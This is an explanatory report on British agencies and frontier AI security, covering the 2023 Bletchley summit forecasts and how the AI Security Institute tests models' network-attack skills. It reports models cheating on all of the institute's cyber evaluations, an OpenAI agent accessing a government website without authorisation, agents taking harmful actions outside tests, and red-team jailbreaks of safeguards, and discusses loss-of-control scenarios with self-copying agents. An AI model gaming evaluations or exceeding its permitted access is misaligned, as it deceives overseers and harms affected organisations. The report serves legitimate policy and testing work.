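# GCHQ, the National Cyber Force and the Security of Frontier AI Models

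## Who the agencies are and what the terms mean

The Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) is Britain's signals intelligence and cyber agency. Its staff gather intelligence from foreign communications and help defend British networks. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. They matter to both jobs because the best of them can now find flaws in software and work through an attack on a simulated company network without human help.

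Four bodies besides GCHQ are relevant to this report. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is GCHQ's public-facing arm for cyber defence and advice. The National Cyber Force (NCF) carries out Britain's offensive cyber operations. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a civilian research organisation that tests frontier models, and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3) coordinates cyber defence across government departments. Most of what the public knows about GCHQ and the NCF comes from the agencies' own accounts, whereas AISI publishes at least part of its research.

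### GCHQ, its two cyber arms and GC3

GCHQ is more than a century old, but its current legal basis dates from the *Intelligence Services Act 1994*. Section 3 gives it two functions. The first is to monitor, use or interfere with electromagnetic and other emissions and the equipment that produces them, and to obtain information from those sources and from encrypted material. The second is to give advice and assistance on languages, cryptography and the protection of information.

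Parliament allowed GCHQ to use its interception and interference function only in the interests of national security, in the interests of the country's economic well-being where people outside the British Islands are concerned, or in support of the prevention or detection of serious crime. The advisory function has no such list of purposes, and a later amendment opened it to private organisations and the general public, "in the United Kingdom or elsewhere". On a plain reading, GCHQ can advise a foreign AI company on how to protect its models without relying on any of the three purposes, but it would need one of them to intrude into an adversary's computers.

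The Foreign Secretary is responsible for GCHQ and issues the warrants under which it uses its investigatory powers, according to the UK government's 2025 guide to the national security community. The guide lists five missions for GCHQ: counter-terrorism, cyber security, serious and organised crime, support to defence, and "strategic advantage", which covers state threats and British prosperity. The director must report to the Prime Minister on the agency's work every year.

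The NCSC has operated since October 2016 (IBTimes UK, *Nerve centre for UK cybersecurity officially opens*). It is part of GCHQ, not a separate agency, so it has the same statutory basis. Its staff deal with nationally significant cyber incidents, warn of emerging threats and help businesses and citizens improve their security. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, described it to Parliament as the national technical authority for cyber security, "including AI" (Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*). Its remit therefore covers the security of AI systems themselves as well as networks.

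The NCF is a partnership of four organisations under one command: the Ministry of Defence, GCHQ, MI6 (Britain's foreign intelligence service) and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The government set it up in 2020 and publicly acknowledged it on 19 November of that year in *National Cyber Force Transforms country's cyber capabilities to protect UK*. Its commander reports jointly to the director of GCHQ and to the general in charge of the Ministry of Defence's Cyber & Specialist Operations Command, according to the National Cyber Force's *About us*. The Foreign and Defence Secretaries are jointly answerable for its operations under existing intelligence and investigatory powers law (National Cyber Force, 2021).

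The NCF and the NCSC both work against hostile cyber activity. NCSC staff make British systems harder to attack, while NCF operators target the adversary's own use of technology, for instance to disrupt a terrorist group or counter a state disinformation campaign. The NCF gives only general examples like these and does not publicly confirm what happens in particular operations.

GC3 has a narrower job than either. It coordinates the response to serious threats, vulnerabilities and incidents that affect government, while the NCSC serves the whole country. Ministers announced a Cyber Coordination Centre in the UK government's *First ever Government Cyber Security Strategy to step up Britain’s defence*, and GC3 started work in 2023. The Government Security Group's *Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3)* describes it as a collaboration between the Government Digital Service, the NCSC and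 the cyber security teams of central departments.

### The AI Security Institute

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government set up in June 2023 to build its own expertise on advanced AI. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, had met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street that year. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), he later recalled them saying that the pace of development surprised even them. In November 2023, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced that the UK would have an AI Safety Institute. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, described it as the first state-backed organisation of its kind and gave it a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI".

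Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* set out a focus on risks with security implications, such as cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons, and a new team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office. It said that the institute would draw on the NCSC's expertise and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, and he told Parliament that the new name better reflected what the team had always worked on. The criminal misuse team was new, but otherwise the renaming seems to have clarified the institute's priorities for outsiders more than it changed them.

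The institute's staff test leading models before and after release, study ways to reduce the risks they find, and brief policymakers in Britain and allied governments. By mid-2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to the AI Security Institute's *About* page. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) reports that the autumn 2026 Budget added another £120 million. These are large sums for a body of this type, but AISI is a unit of a government department with no regulatory power, and it cannot oblige a company to hand over a model. Developers grant pre-deployment access, which is permission for an outside body to test a model before its release, through voluntary agreements, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted in October 2026.

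### Which department is responsible now

AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for most of its existence. Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026 and distributed DSIT's functions among other ministries. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet of 22 July assigned AISI, AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector to the Cabinet Office.

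The Cabinet Office sponsors the AI Security Institute (AISI), but not all official websites reflect this. The institute's page on GOV.UK, the government's central website, lists it under the Cabinet Office. The standard footer on the institute's own website still listed it under DSIT at the end of November 2026, even beneath a letter to the Prime Minister from its directors (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The footer is most likely out of date, and the fact sheet is the better authority because it records the decision itself.

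Cyber security policy moved to the expanded Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), SC Magazine UK reported. This is why reports from October 2026 mention a different ministry. Liz Lloyd, the minister who held the cyber brief at DSIT, took a post at DCMS, according to The Record's *Andy Burnham signals continuity on UK cyber policy* (2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, sits in both the Cabinet Office and the business department, according to Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government* (2026).

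GC3's current department is less certain. In June 2025, Keir Starmer, Burnham's predecessor, moved responsibility for the cyber security of government and the public sector from the Cabinet Office to DSIT, to join it to the Government Digital Service (Starmer (2025), in *Machinery of Government*). The Government Digital Service moved to DCMS in July 2026. GC3 presumably moved with it, but the fact sheet does not mention GC3.

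AI testing and government cyber defence are again the responsibility of different departments, after about thirteen months under a single secretary of state. Since July 2026, AISI has answered to the Cabinet Office, while DCMS has been responsible for cyber policy. The NCSC, through GCHQ, remains under the Foreign Secretary.

### Four relations between AI and cyber security

The phrase "AI cyber risk" can refer to quite different situations, and the responsible body depends on which of them is meant.

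Attackers may use AI as a tool. On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a parliamentary committee that there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyber-attack on the work and pensions ministry that had forced services offline the week before (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). "Assisted" could mean that AI performed much or little of the attack. The NCSC assesses such threats and deals with the serious incidents that result. AISI measures how much a given model could help an attacker, and the NCF's stated purpose includes countering the people behind serious attacks.

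Defenders can also use AI. In 2026 GC3 led weekly sessions, with specialists from AISI and the NCSC, in which teams from nine government organisations used frontier models to search public government code for weaknesses. They recorded 407 findings in a month, and the model usage cost £13,000, according to the UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*.

In other cases the AI system is the target. Somebody may try to steal a model, corrupt it or manipulate it into ignoring its restrictions. AISI has a "red team", a group that attacks a system to expose its weaknesses. The Star reported that in 2026 the team needed about six hours to get past the protections on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips. The team shares such results with the companies so that they can fix the weaknesses. The NCSC is the technical authority for protecting AI systems, while AISI concentrates on whether the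 protections against misuse work.

Finally, an AI system may take harmful actions that nobody asked for. This usually involves an agent, a model that operates software and pursues a task over many steps with little supervision. Narayan cited an incident in Australia earlier in 2026 in which an OpenAI agent accessed information on a government website without authorisation (The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*). No single British body was clearly responsible for such events at that point. On 12 October 2026 Narayan announced that DCMS, the NCSC and AISI would together develop ways to respond to and contain them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

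An intrusion by a criminal using an AI model may look much the same to the targeted organisation as one by an AI agent acting unasked. The difference is whether a person intended the harm. If someone did, investigators can pursue that person and the state can try to deter them. Otherwise, the remedy has to come from the developer or operator, who can change how the agent was trained, what it can reach and who monitors it. Some cases fall into more than one category. For example, an attacker may target a company's AI agent, take it over and then use it as a tool against the company.

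### Terms used in testing

Models stop counting as "frontier" as better ones arrive. GC3's account of its 2026 sessions gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as recent examples. By December AISI was reporting on GPT-6.2 Astra. A finding about "frontier models" therefore needs a date, and preferably the name of a model.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when it tries, which is different from what its released version will do. Developers add safeguards to released models: training to refuse certain requests, classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers) and monitoring of how customers use the service. Testers measuring the underlying ability have these switched off. In a cyber test that AISI reported on 1 December 2026, two OpenAI models without safeguards attacked a simulated network that had no human defenders, according to The Straits Times'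 *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. Both models solved the test, which shows that the ability exists, but not that an ordinary customer could get the same help or that the attack would work against a defended network. A failed test is weaker evidence, because the model might have succeeded with better tools or more time. Even a success can understate what a model can do. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because new kinds of behaviour it had observed in the two models led it to believe that their capabilities probably went beyond what it had reported.

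A vulnerability is a flaw in software or configuration that an attacker can use. GC3's teams found one in code supporting a key government digital service that would have let an outsider run their own commands on the systems behind it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, and so has had no days to fix. Some of GC3's 407 findings were already understood and offset by other protections, while others were previously unknown. Scanning for known flaws is a long-established practice, but an AI model that reliably finds unknown ones gives its user, whether attacker or defender, a head start.

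An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numerical parameters that training produced. Anyone with suitable computers can run the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer can neither monitor its use nor withdraw it. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and sells access. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays near its 2026 size, the safeguards on a closed model restrict access to a given level of cyber capability for roughly half a year, after which users can get a comparable open-weight model and remove its safeguards.

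## The cyber risks discussed at the 2023 AI Safety Summit

About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 for the AI Safety Summit. The British government chose to focus the summit on two kinds of risk, according to its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023): misuse, for example by an attacker who uses AI to help with a biological or cyber-attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. Cyber risk falls under both, because attackers can misuse a model, and an AI agent can take actions nobody asked for.

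On the first day of the summit, twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union agreed to the text published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories said they were "especially concerned" by the risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The Declaration contains no forecasts about cyber-attacks and no measures aimed at them. ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* reported that some observers wanted it to be more specific. The specific claims are in three papers that the British government published the week before.

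### The papers and their sources

The main paper was the UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper on capabilities and risks. It came out on 25 October, after a panel of outside experts had commented on it, and did not represent government policy (UK government 2023, publication page). It had two annexes at the time. *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* looked ahead to 2030. *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* covered generative AI (systems that create text, images or other content) over roughly the next 18 months.

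Only Annex B lists intelligence among its sources, citing "intelligence assessments" alongside research, expert insights and open material. It names no agency and does not show which judgements rest on secret information. GCHQ is a plausible contributor, given the NCSC's work on cyber threats, but that is an inference. The Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, produced Annex A using desk research and input from more than 50 experts.

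In *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, the UK government described the report on frontier AI as drawing on intelligence assessments, without distinguishing the discussion paper from its annexes. The discussion paper's footnotes on cyber risk cite academic papers, news stories and posts by security companies, and the footnote for its claim about less skilled attackers cites Annex B. Intelligence therefore seems to have reached the discussion paper mainly through that annex.

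Annex B also assigns percentages to its probability terms. "Almost certain" means 95–100%, "highly likely" 80–90%, "likely" 55–75%, "unlikely" 25–35% and "highly unlikely" 10–20%. The discussion paper uses many of the same terms but does not define them, so these percentages apply only to Annex B.

### Forecasts about attackers

The most confident cyber forecast was the government's judgement in Annex B that generative AI would "almost certainly" enable less sophisticated attackers to carry out attacks that had been beyond them. The evidence in the discussion paper was that models could advise on methods of attack, criticise a plan and find information about a target, and that users frequently got around the safeguards. However, officials wrote that the help was limited because models often invented facts or gave useless answers. Participants in the summit's session on misuse thought that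 GPT-4 and its equivalents made attacks "slightly easier" for less sophisticated actors, according to the chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

The near-certainty was therefore about the direction of change, and there was little evidence of how large the change would be. Three years later, the direction looks right, since open-weight models now have cyber skills only months behind those of frontier models, but this does not show how many novices have used them successfully.

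Officials also expected open-source models to improve, but thought it "highly unlikely" that they would be more capable than the leading commercial models by 2025. AISI's later comparison supported this forecast, finding that open-source models still trailed on cyber skills.

In Annex B, the government also predicted that generative AI would "increase sharply the speed and scale of some threats", and that its use by criminals was "highly likely" to make scams, fraud and ransomware more frequent and more sophisticated. The discussion paper bases its reasoning on the expected effects of automation rather than on measurements of attacks. Many attacks need human effort at each step, so an attacker who can automate those steps can attack more targets. An AI system can also act faster than the people defending a network.

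Later judgements are consistent with the concerns raised at the summit but do not settle the matter, because they are warnings and reports of concern rather than counts of attacks. The UK's cyber agency later warned that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks, as the AI Safety Institute recalled a year after the summit. The 2026 edition of the international scientific report that began at Bletchley found growing concern about AI in cyber-attacks and deepfakes, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*.

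The evidence on phishing was better, because criminals were already using AI for it. The discussion paper describes systems that gather information about targets, imitate the voices of people the targets trust and write persuasive messages to individuals. It cites Hazell's 2023 paper *Large Language Models Can Be Used To Effectively Scale Spear Phishing Campaigns*. It also cites a government survey for the point that most attackers get into an organisation by deceiving somebody. Officials thought that information gathering and targeting were "highly likely" to become more effective. The 2026 concern about deepfakes fits this forecast, at least for impersonation.

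Officials distinguished between using AI to copy malware, or malicious software, and using it to invent new malware. They considered it realistic that AI would help attackers to reproduce or vary existing malware. Researchers had shown this was possible by using AI to help create viruses that changed over time to avoid detection. The security company Check Point had also reported in 2022 that users of hacking forums claimed to be rewriting malware with ChatGPT, but this evidence rests on the users' own accounts.

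The two papers differ in emphasis on novel malware. Annex B says criminals are "less likely" to succeed with it before 2025, a phrase that does not appear on Annex B's own likelihood scale. The discussion paper states that AI systems "create new attack techniques", such as malware that stays harmless until it detects its intended victim. That example comes from a 2018 conference presentation, four years before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about frontier models. The forecast about criminals is hard to check because finished malware may not show whether a person or a model wrote it.

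Officials were even more cautious about fully automated attacks. They described experiments in finding vulnerabilities and evading detection as "significantly less mature" than phishing or copying malware, and thought it "unlikely" that generative AI would fully automate hacking by 2025. On the annex's scale, "unlikely" meant a chance of about one in four to one in three. The forecast seems to have held for the period it covered, but not for long afterwards. In 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had improved significantly on multi-step simulated attacks, and two OpenAI models later solved such a test on a network without human defenders.

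The Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for the years up to 2030 in Annex A. In one, open-source developers produce highly autonomous agents in the late 2020s. Some of these agents take over other people's data and computing power to complete their tasks, and AI-based attacks on infrastructure and public services become much more frequent and severe. In another, many suppliers sell moderately capable systems, and businesses and public bodies struggle with the volume of cyber-attacks and fraud. The office stressed that scenarios are not predictions, and it deliberately left out any that were largely benign, so the prominence of cyber-attacks in them is weak evidence of how likely the attacks were. It published an updated set on 15 June 2026, according to the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026).

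### Attacks on AI systems and models beyond control

AI systems were also potential targets. According to Annex B, organisations that built generative AI into critical functions would give attackers new ways in. An attacker might corrupt training data, extract sensitive information from it, hijack a model's output, target a system's computing power or make the system misclassify information. Officials treated these attacks as an existing weakness but gave no probability for them. The discussion paper cites Zou and colleagues' *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) as evidence that researchers could automatically construct inputs that led some models to ignore their safeguards. Work by AISI's red team shows that this weakness has persisted.

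Theft of a whole model received less attention. Officials warned that developers would need to invest much more in security to withstand the best-resourced attackers, who could use and modify a stolen model without detection. They cited a study by Nevo and Lahav that was still unpublished, so readers could not check it. According to the chairs' summaries, participants in the session on developers' responsibilities agreed that better cybersecurity was "a foundational measure" for all developers.

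Loss of control was the most disputed risk. According to the discussion paper, an AI system would actively reduce human control only if it were disposed to do so and capable of succeeding against countermeasures. The disposition could come from a malicious instruction or from goals that the developers did not intend. Cyber skills matter to the capability, because a model that can exploit vulnerabilities might gain money, computing power or access to critical infrastructure. If it could also copy itself and adapt, it would be much harder to stop.

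There was some evidence for both conditions, but only from experiments. Researchers had observed many examples of unintended goals in the laboratory. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), by the testing group ARC Evals, found that AI agents could perform some of the tasks relevant to copying themselves. No system could yet complete the whole process. Participants in the session on loss of control noted that existing models needed human prompting and generally failed when they had to plan over time.

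Officials gave no probability for loss of control either. They recorded that many experts thought it very unlikely, while many others considered it a real possibility that could be permanent and catastrophic. The Government Office for Science found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future models. This is a weak claim, because it is difficult to rule out anything about systems that do not exist. The 2026 incident in Australia involving an OpenAI agent was a much milder kind of event.

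### Benefits for defenders

Officials also thought it "highly likely" that frontier AI would help defenders to spot unusual activity, scan for weaknesses and deal with threats from insiders. Spotting unusual activity could help defenders against fast attacks, and scanning could let them fix flaws before attackers find them. Officials identified no defensive use specific to phishing. Attacks on AI systems would need "new and bespoke" responses, so a better model would not be enough by itself.

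The evidence for these benefits was modest too. The discussion paper cites articles on how security analysts could use AI, and a $20 million American competition to develop AI for cyber defence. The competition showed that governments were willing to pay for such tools, but not that the tools worked. Officials also warned that defence might lag behind attack in the short term, because finding and repairing flaws with AI might require much more capable models, a point for which they cited Pearce and colleagues' *Examining Zero-Shot Vulnerability Repair with Large Language Models*. They called the eventual balance between attack and defence uncertain. GC3's sessions in 2026 suggest that the forecast about scanning has held up, but flaws still have to be repaired once they are found.

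### Present harms or future ones

Before the summit began, critics objected that it favoured speculative dangers over harms AI was already causing. Gizmodo's *This AI Safety Summit Is a Doomers Paradise* (2023) predicted that anyone who wanted a practical discussion of near-term risks would be disappointed. It listed AI-assisted cyber-attacks alongside bioweapons and a manipulative AI "love interest".

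Rishi Sunak had argued against regulating a technology that nobody yet understood. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute replied that this ignored years of research on how AI works and on its social and ethical risks. He thought that if the government waited, companies would decide how to design and use the technology and the state would only be able to react.

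Some people inside the process shared the concern. The session on AI in society concluded that known models already posed an "existential threat" to democracy, human rights and equality. The Government Office for Science wrote in Annex A that focusing on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones "would be inefficient". It argued that future risks would include worse versions of current ones, so measures against the harms of 2023 would also help prepare for them.

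The UK government replied in its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) that work on frontier risks and work on existing harms were "not mutually exclusive". Sunak had taken the same position in his speech of 26 October, and the discussion paper included sections on bias, misinformation and jobs. This answers the criticism that the government had ignored present harms, but not the criticism of its priorities. The two agreements of 2 November, on testing and on a scientific report, were both about frontier AI. For present harms, the chair pointed largely to work in other forums, such as the Council of Europe's negotiations on an AI treaty.

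The objection is weaker for cyber risk than for loss of control. Criminals were already using AI to deceive people, and officials had ranked digital risks, including cyber-attacks and fraud, as the most likely and most serious up to 2025.

### What governments and companies agreed about testing

A smaller group met on the second day to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. China had signed the Declaration but is not on this list.

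The participants agreed on the need to assess new models rigorously before and after release, including for harmful capabilities. Developers would remain responsible for devising and carrying out safety tests. Governments recognised an "increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders also evaluated the models developed in their countries. They planned to invest in their own testing capacity "depending on their circumstances", to share results where safe and to work towards common standards. The companies agreed to support independent testing of the next iteration of their models, according to the Chair's Summary.

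Sunak had made the case for state testing a week earlier, in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He argued that only the developers were testing the safety of AI, and that they were competing to build the best models quickly. He added that "only governments can properly assess the risks to national security". A likely reason is that a model's danger depends on who might use it as well as on what it can do. A developer can measure how well its model finds software flaws, but intelligence agencies are better placed to know which hostile groups lack that skill and would want it.

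Officials also judged it "highly likely" in Annex B that governments would not have full insight into the progress of private companies. This remains at least partly true, since AISI sees unreleased models only when their developers agree. Testing offered a way to combine the government's knowledge with the companies'.

National security also gave Britain a claim to test models from abroad. The governments' main commitment covered models developed in their own countries, and most of the companies present were American. However, the text preserved every government's responsibility to protect its citizens from critical national security risks when a model is used in its country. It gave no role to GCHQ or the NCSC by name. Britain's contribution was the new AI Safety Institute, a civilian body, as the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* confirmed.

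Ministers and officials described the agreement in stronger terms than its text supports. The chair called it "state-led testing". A UK government press release presented it as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for judging whether their models were safe. Sunak told the closing session that models would also be monitored during training, according to City AM's *No more marking own homework on AI says Sunak*, but the agreed text covers only tests before and after release. The Chair's Summary lists government testing during training among the "more ambitious policies" that participants wanted to discuss again.

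Nothing in the agreement required a company to hand over a model, set a deadline for doing so or prevented the release of a model that did badly. Several participants thought the voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Some suggested that governments should, in certain circumstances, presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe. Sunak had already ruled out a "rush to regulate", and the summit left these proposals for later meetings.

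The AI Safety Institute's first task was to have its tests ready for the next generation of models, some of which companies expected to release in 2024. In an early account of its approach, the institute reported that it had about two dozen researchers and 22 partner organisations.

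## How models are tested for the ability to attack networks

AISI has tested the cyber skills of AI models since 2023 and has made the tests harder as the models have improved. At first, researchers questioned a chatbot and graded its answers. They then gave models small hacking puzzles to solve, and later whole simulated networks to attack. AISI still uses both, the puzzles to test individual skills and the networks to test whether a model can combine many skills.

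### Narrow tasks

The puzzles, which AISI calls narrow cyber tasks, use the capture-the-flag format from hacking competitions. A tester hides a string of characters, the flag, on a computer with a security weakness. The model works as an agent, running commands and reading the results, and passes if it returns the right string.

Software can mark such a test by comparing two strings. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the institute's test environments, Ghanem (2025) explained that this was a large part of the test's appeal. Developers often give AISI only a short time with an unreleased model, so the institute needed tests it could run and mark automatically.

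The drawback is that the result is pass or fail, so a model that fails at the last moment gets the same mark as one that never started. AISI's researchers therefore also analyse the agent's logs, and sometimes divide a task into checkpoints. In other sessions, a specialist gives the model hints as it works, to see how much help it needs. A correct flag also does not always show that a model has the intended skill. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

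Some tasks come from public competitions. Hundreds of people may have attempted them, so their difficulty is easy to gauge. But competitors often publish their solutions, which may then be included in a model's training data. AISI also commissions private tasks based on the threats it wants to study, and has people attempt them to measure how hard they are.

The suite had 95 tasks when AISI tested GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and 96 by July. The tasks cover finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, attacking websites, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes four tiers of difficulty by the experience a person would typically need. "Technical non-expert" tasks suit someone with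 a technical background but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst. "Apprentice" tasks call for roughly one to three years in cyber security, "practitioner" tasks three to ten, and "expert" tasks more than ten.

A model's pass rate is an average over tasks and attempts. In 2026, AISI typically gave each model five attempts at a task. If a model finds the flag in four of five attempts at one task and in one of five at another, its pass rate across the two tasks is 50%.

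Digital Watch reported that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the expert tier, Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model had completed a task at this level before April 2025, so models reached these scores in about a year.

The order of the top two models means much less than their large lead over the older models. All four percentages would fit a total of 105 attempts, five at each of 21 tasks. If that was the design, GPT-5.5 led Mythos Preview by three successful attempts. AISI had also given Mythos Preview a score of 73% a few weeks earlier, which would have put it ahead.

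### What a cyber range adds

An intruder in a company's network may have to carry out dozens of steps across several computers, and something learned on one machine may only become useful on another. Narrow tasks test little of this. Ghanem listed their usual shortcomings: most run only on Linux, every machine can see every other, there are few false trails, and almost none include the monitoring a real security team would use. Much of a real attack is also slow exploration, which competition organisers leave out because players find it boring. Ghanem thought this exploration was among the most informative things to test.

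A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model can attempt a complete attack. AISI runs its ranges on virtual machines, which are software imitations of whole computers. This lets its engineers mix operating systems, separate parts of the network with firewalls and install unpatched commercial software without endangering anyone. The engineers first looked at existing ranges, but many were designed to train people and taught one weakness at a time, with little else to explore.

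The security company SpecterOps designed and built the cyber ranges that AISI used for its paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, according to an AISI statement on SpecterOps' page *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations*. The paper compared seven language models on two ranges, a corporate network and an industrial site.

The corporate range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers in four subnets, or separate sections of the network. Its designers built in a 32-step attack route, from initial reconnaissance to control of the entire network. The model starts with a foothold inside the network, so the test does not measure the ability to break in from outside.

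AISI records how many of the 32 steps a model completes in each run and averages the figure over all runs. It also groups the steps into nine milestones, the last of which is full takeover (The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*). Counting steps measures partial progress, unlike checking for a flag. However, some steps may be much harder than others, so a model that completes 16 has not necessarily done half the work.

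AISI acknowledges that the count of steps also does not show whether a model stopped because it lacked the skill for a particular step or because it lost track of a long task. The two explanations would lead to different forecasts, since general improvements in planning could solve the second problem without any new training in cyber security.

AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. This estimate indicates the range's difficulty, and the model's running time may be quite different.

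The industrial range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on a control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Control systems are part of operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. An intruder usually has to get through ordinary office systems to reach them, and Cooling Tower includes both. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested got stuck in the office part. AISI pointed out that this failure was therefore poor evidence about the model's ability to attack industrial equipment.

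### Token budgets and repeated runs

A model reads and writes text in small units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Testers limit how many tokens it may use in one attempt. Within that limit, the model has to plan, run commands, read the output and recover from its mistakes. For the Mythos Preview results, AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the two easier tiers of narrow tasks, 50 million on the two harder tiers and 100 million on the ranges.

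These token limits used to matter less. Older models tended to lose track of what they had done, so extra tokens raised the cost of a test without improving the score. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study by AISI and the testing company Irregular, reports that this changed with models released around November 2025, which could make productive use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allowed. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI had also given the models a tool for condensing the record of their earlier work, which helped them continue for that long, and it could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the tool.

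Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so later gains took more tokens than earlier ones. If going from 10 million to 20 million tokens adds three points, the next three points take another 20 million tokens, and the three after that take another 40 million.

A tight token limit reduces success most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. No model tested completed The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens, so a tester who set the limit at 10 million would have concluded that none of them could do it.

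AISI tests models at several token budgets and plots the results as a curve. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, as it was for Mythos Preview at 100 million tokens, the score is a minimum estimate of the model's ability. Newer models have an advantage overall, but they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

Individual attempts are cheap even with large token budgets. An attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. AISI later reported that a run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Most criminal groups could afford that. Governments find the total cost of testing harder to meet, because a reliable result requires many tasks and several attempts at each.

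Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten runs cost $85 each and three succeed, each success costs about $283. This example is hypothetical, since neither Opus model completed The Last Ones and a more capable model may cost more per token. Still, $283 is much less than an expert's wages for 20 hours.

Tests need to be repeated because the same model can take a different path each time. An attacker could also use a model to make repeated attempts. A model that succeeds in 30% of its attempts has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five, if the attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures. The attempts may not be independent even in a test, and failures are more likely to be noticed on a defended network.

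AISI usually gives a model ten runs on a range, which is enough to show that the model can do something but leaves its reliability very uncertain. If a model succeeds in three of ten runs, the standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 7% to 65%. Small differences between models on a range are therefore weak evidence that one is more capable than another.

### Why testers switch the safeguards off

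A model with its safeguards on may refuse a task that it could easily perform, and the test would then measure the safeguards rather than the ability. For this reason, the AI Security Institute runs its cyber tests with developers' cyber classifiers disabled. Its stated aim is to assess a model's maximum capability, and it calls such settings common practice in the field.

Governments also have a practical reason to test models without safeguards. Safeguards can fail, and a government that had tested only the protected version would not know what risks it then faced. Digital Watch reported that AISI's specialists found a single method that got GPT-5.5 to give prohibited answers to every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed its protections, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from confirming that the final version worked.

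A score on The Last Ones does not measure how often the released version of a model would refuse the same request. AISI tests safeguards separately. The capability tests are themselves risky because AISI has allowed internet access in them, and in 2026 some agents took harmful actions outside the test.

Open-weight models have fewer safeguards for testers to switch off. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a narrow task, mostly in reverse engineering, and AISI got past these refusals by repeating the request a few times. Capability test results for these models are much closer to what any user could obtain.

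### Results on the ranges in 2026

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones and never reached the end. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested averaged 22 steps and finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs. AISI reported in April that it was the first model to do so.

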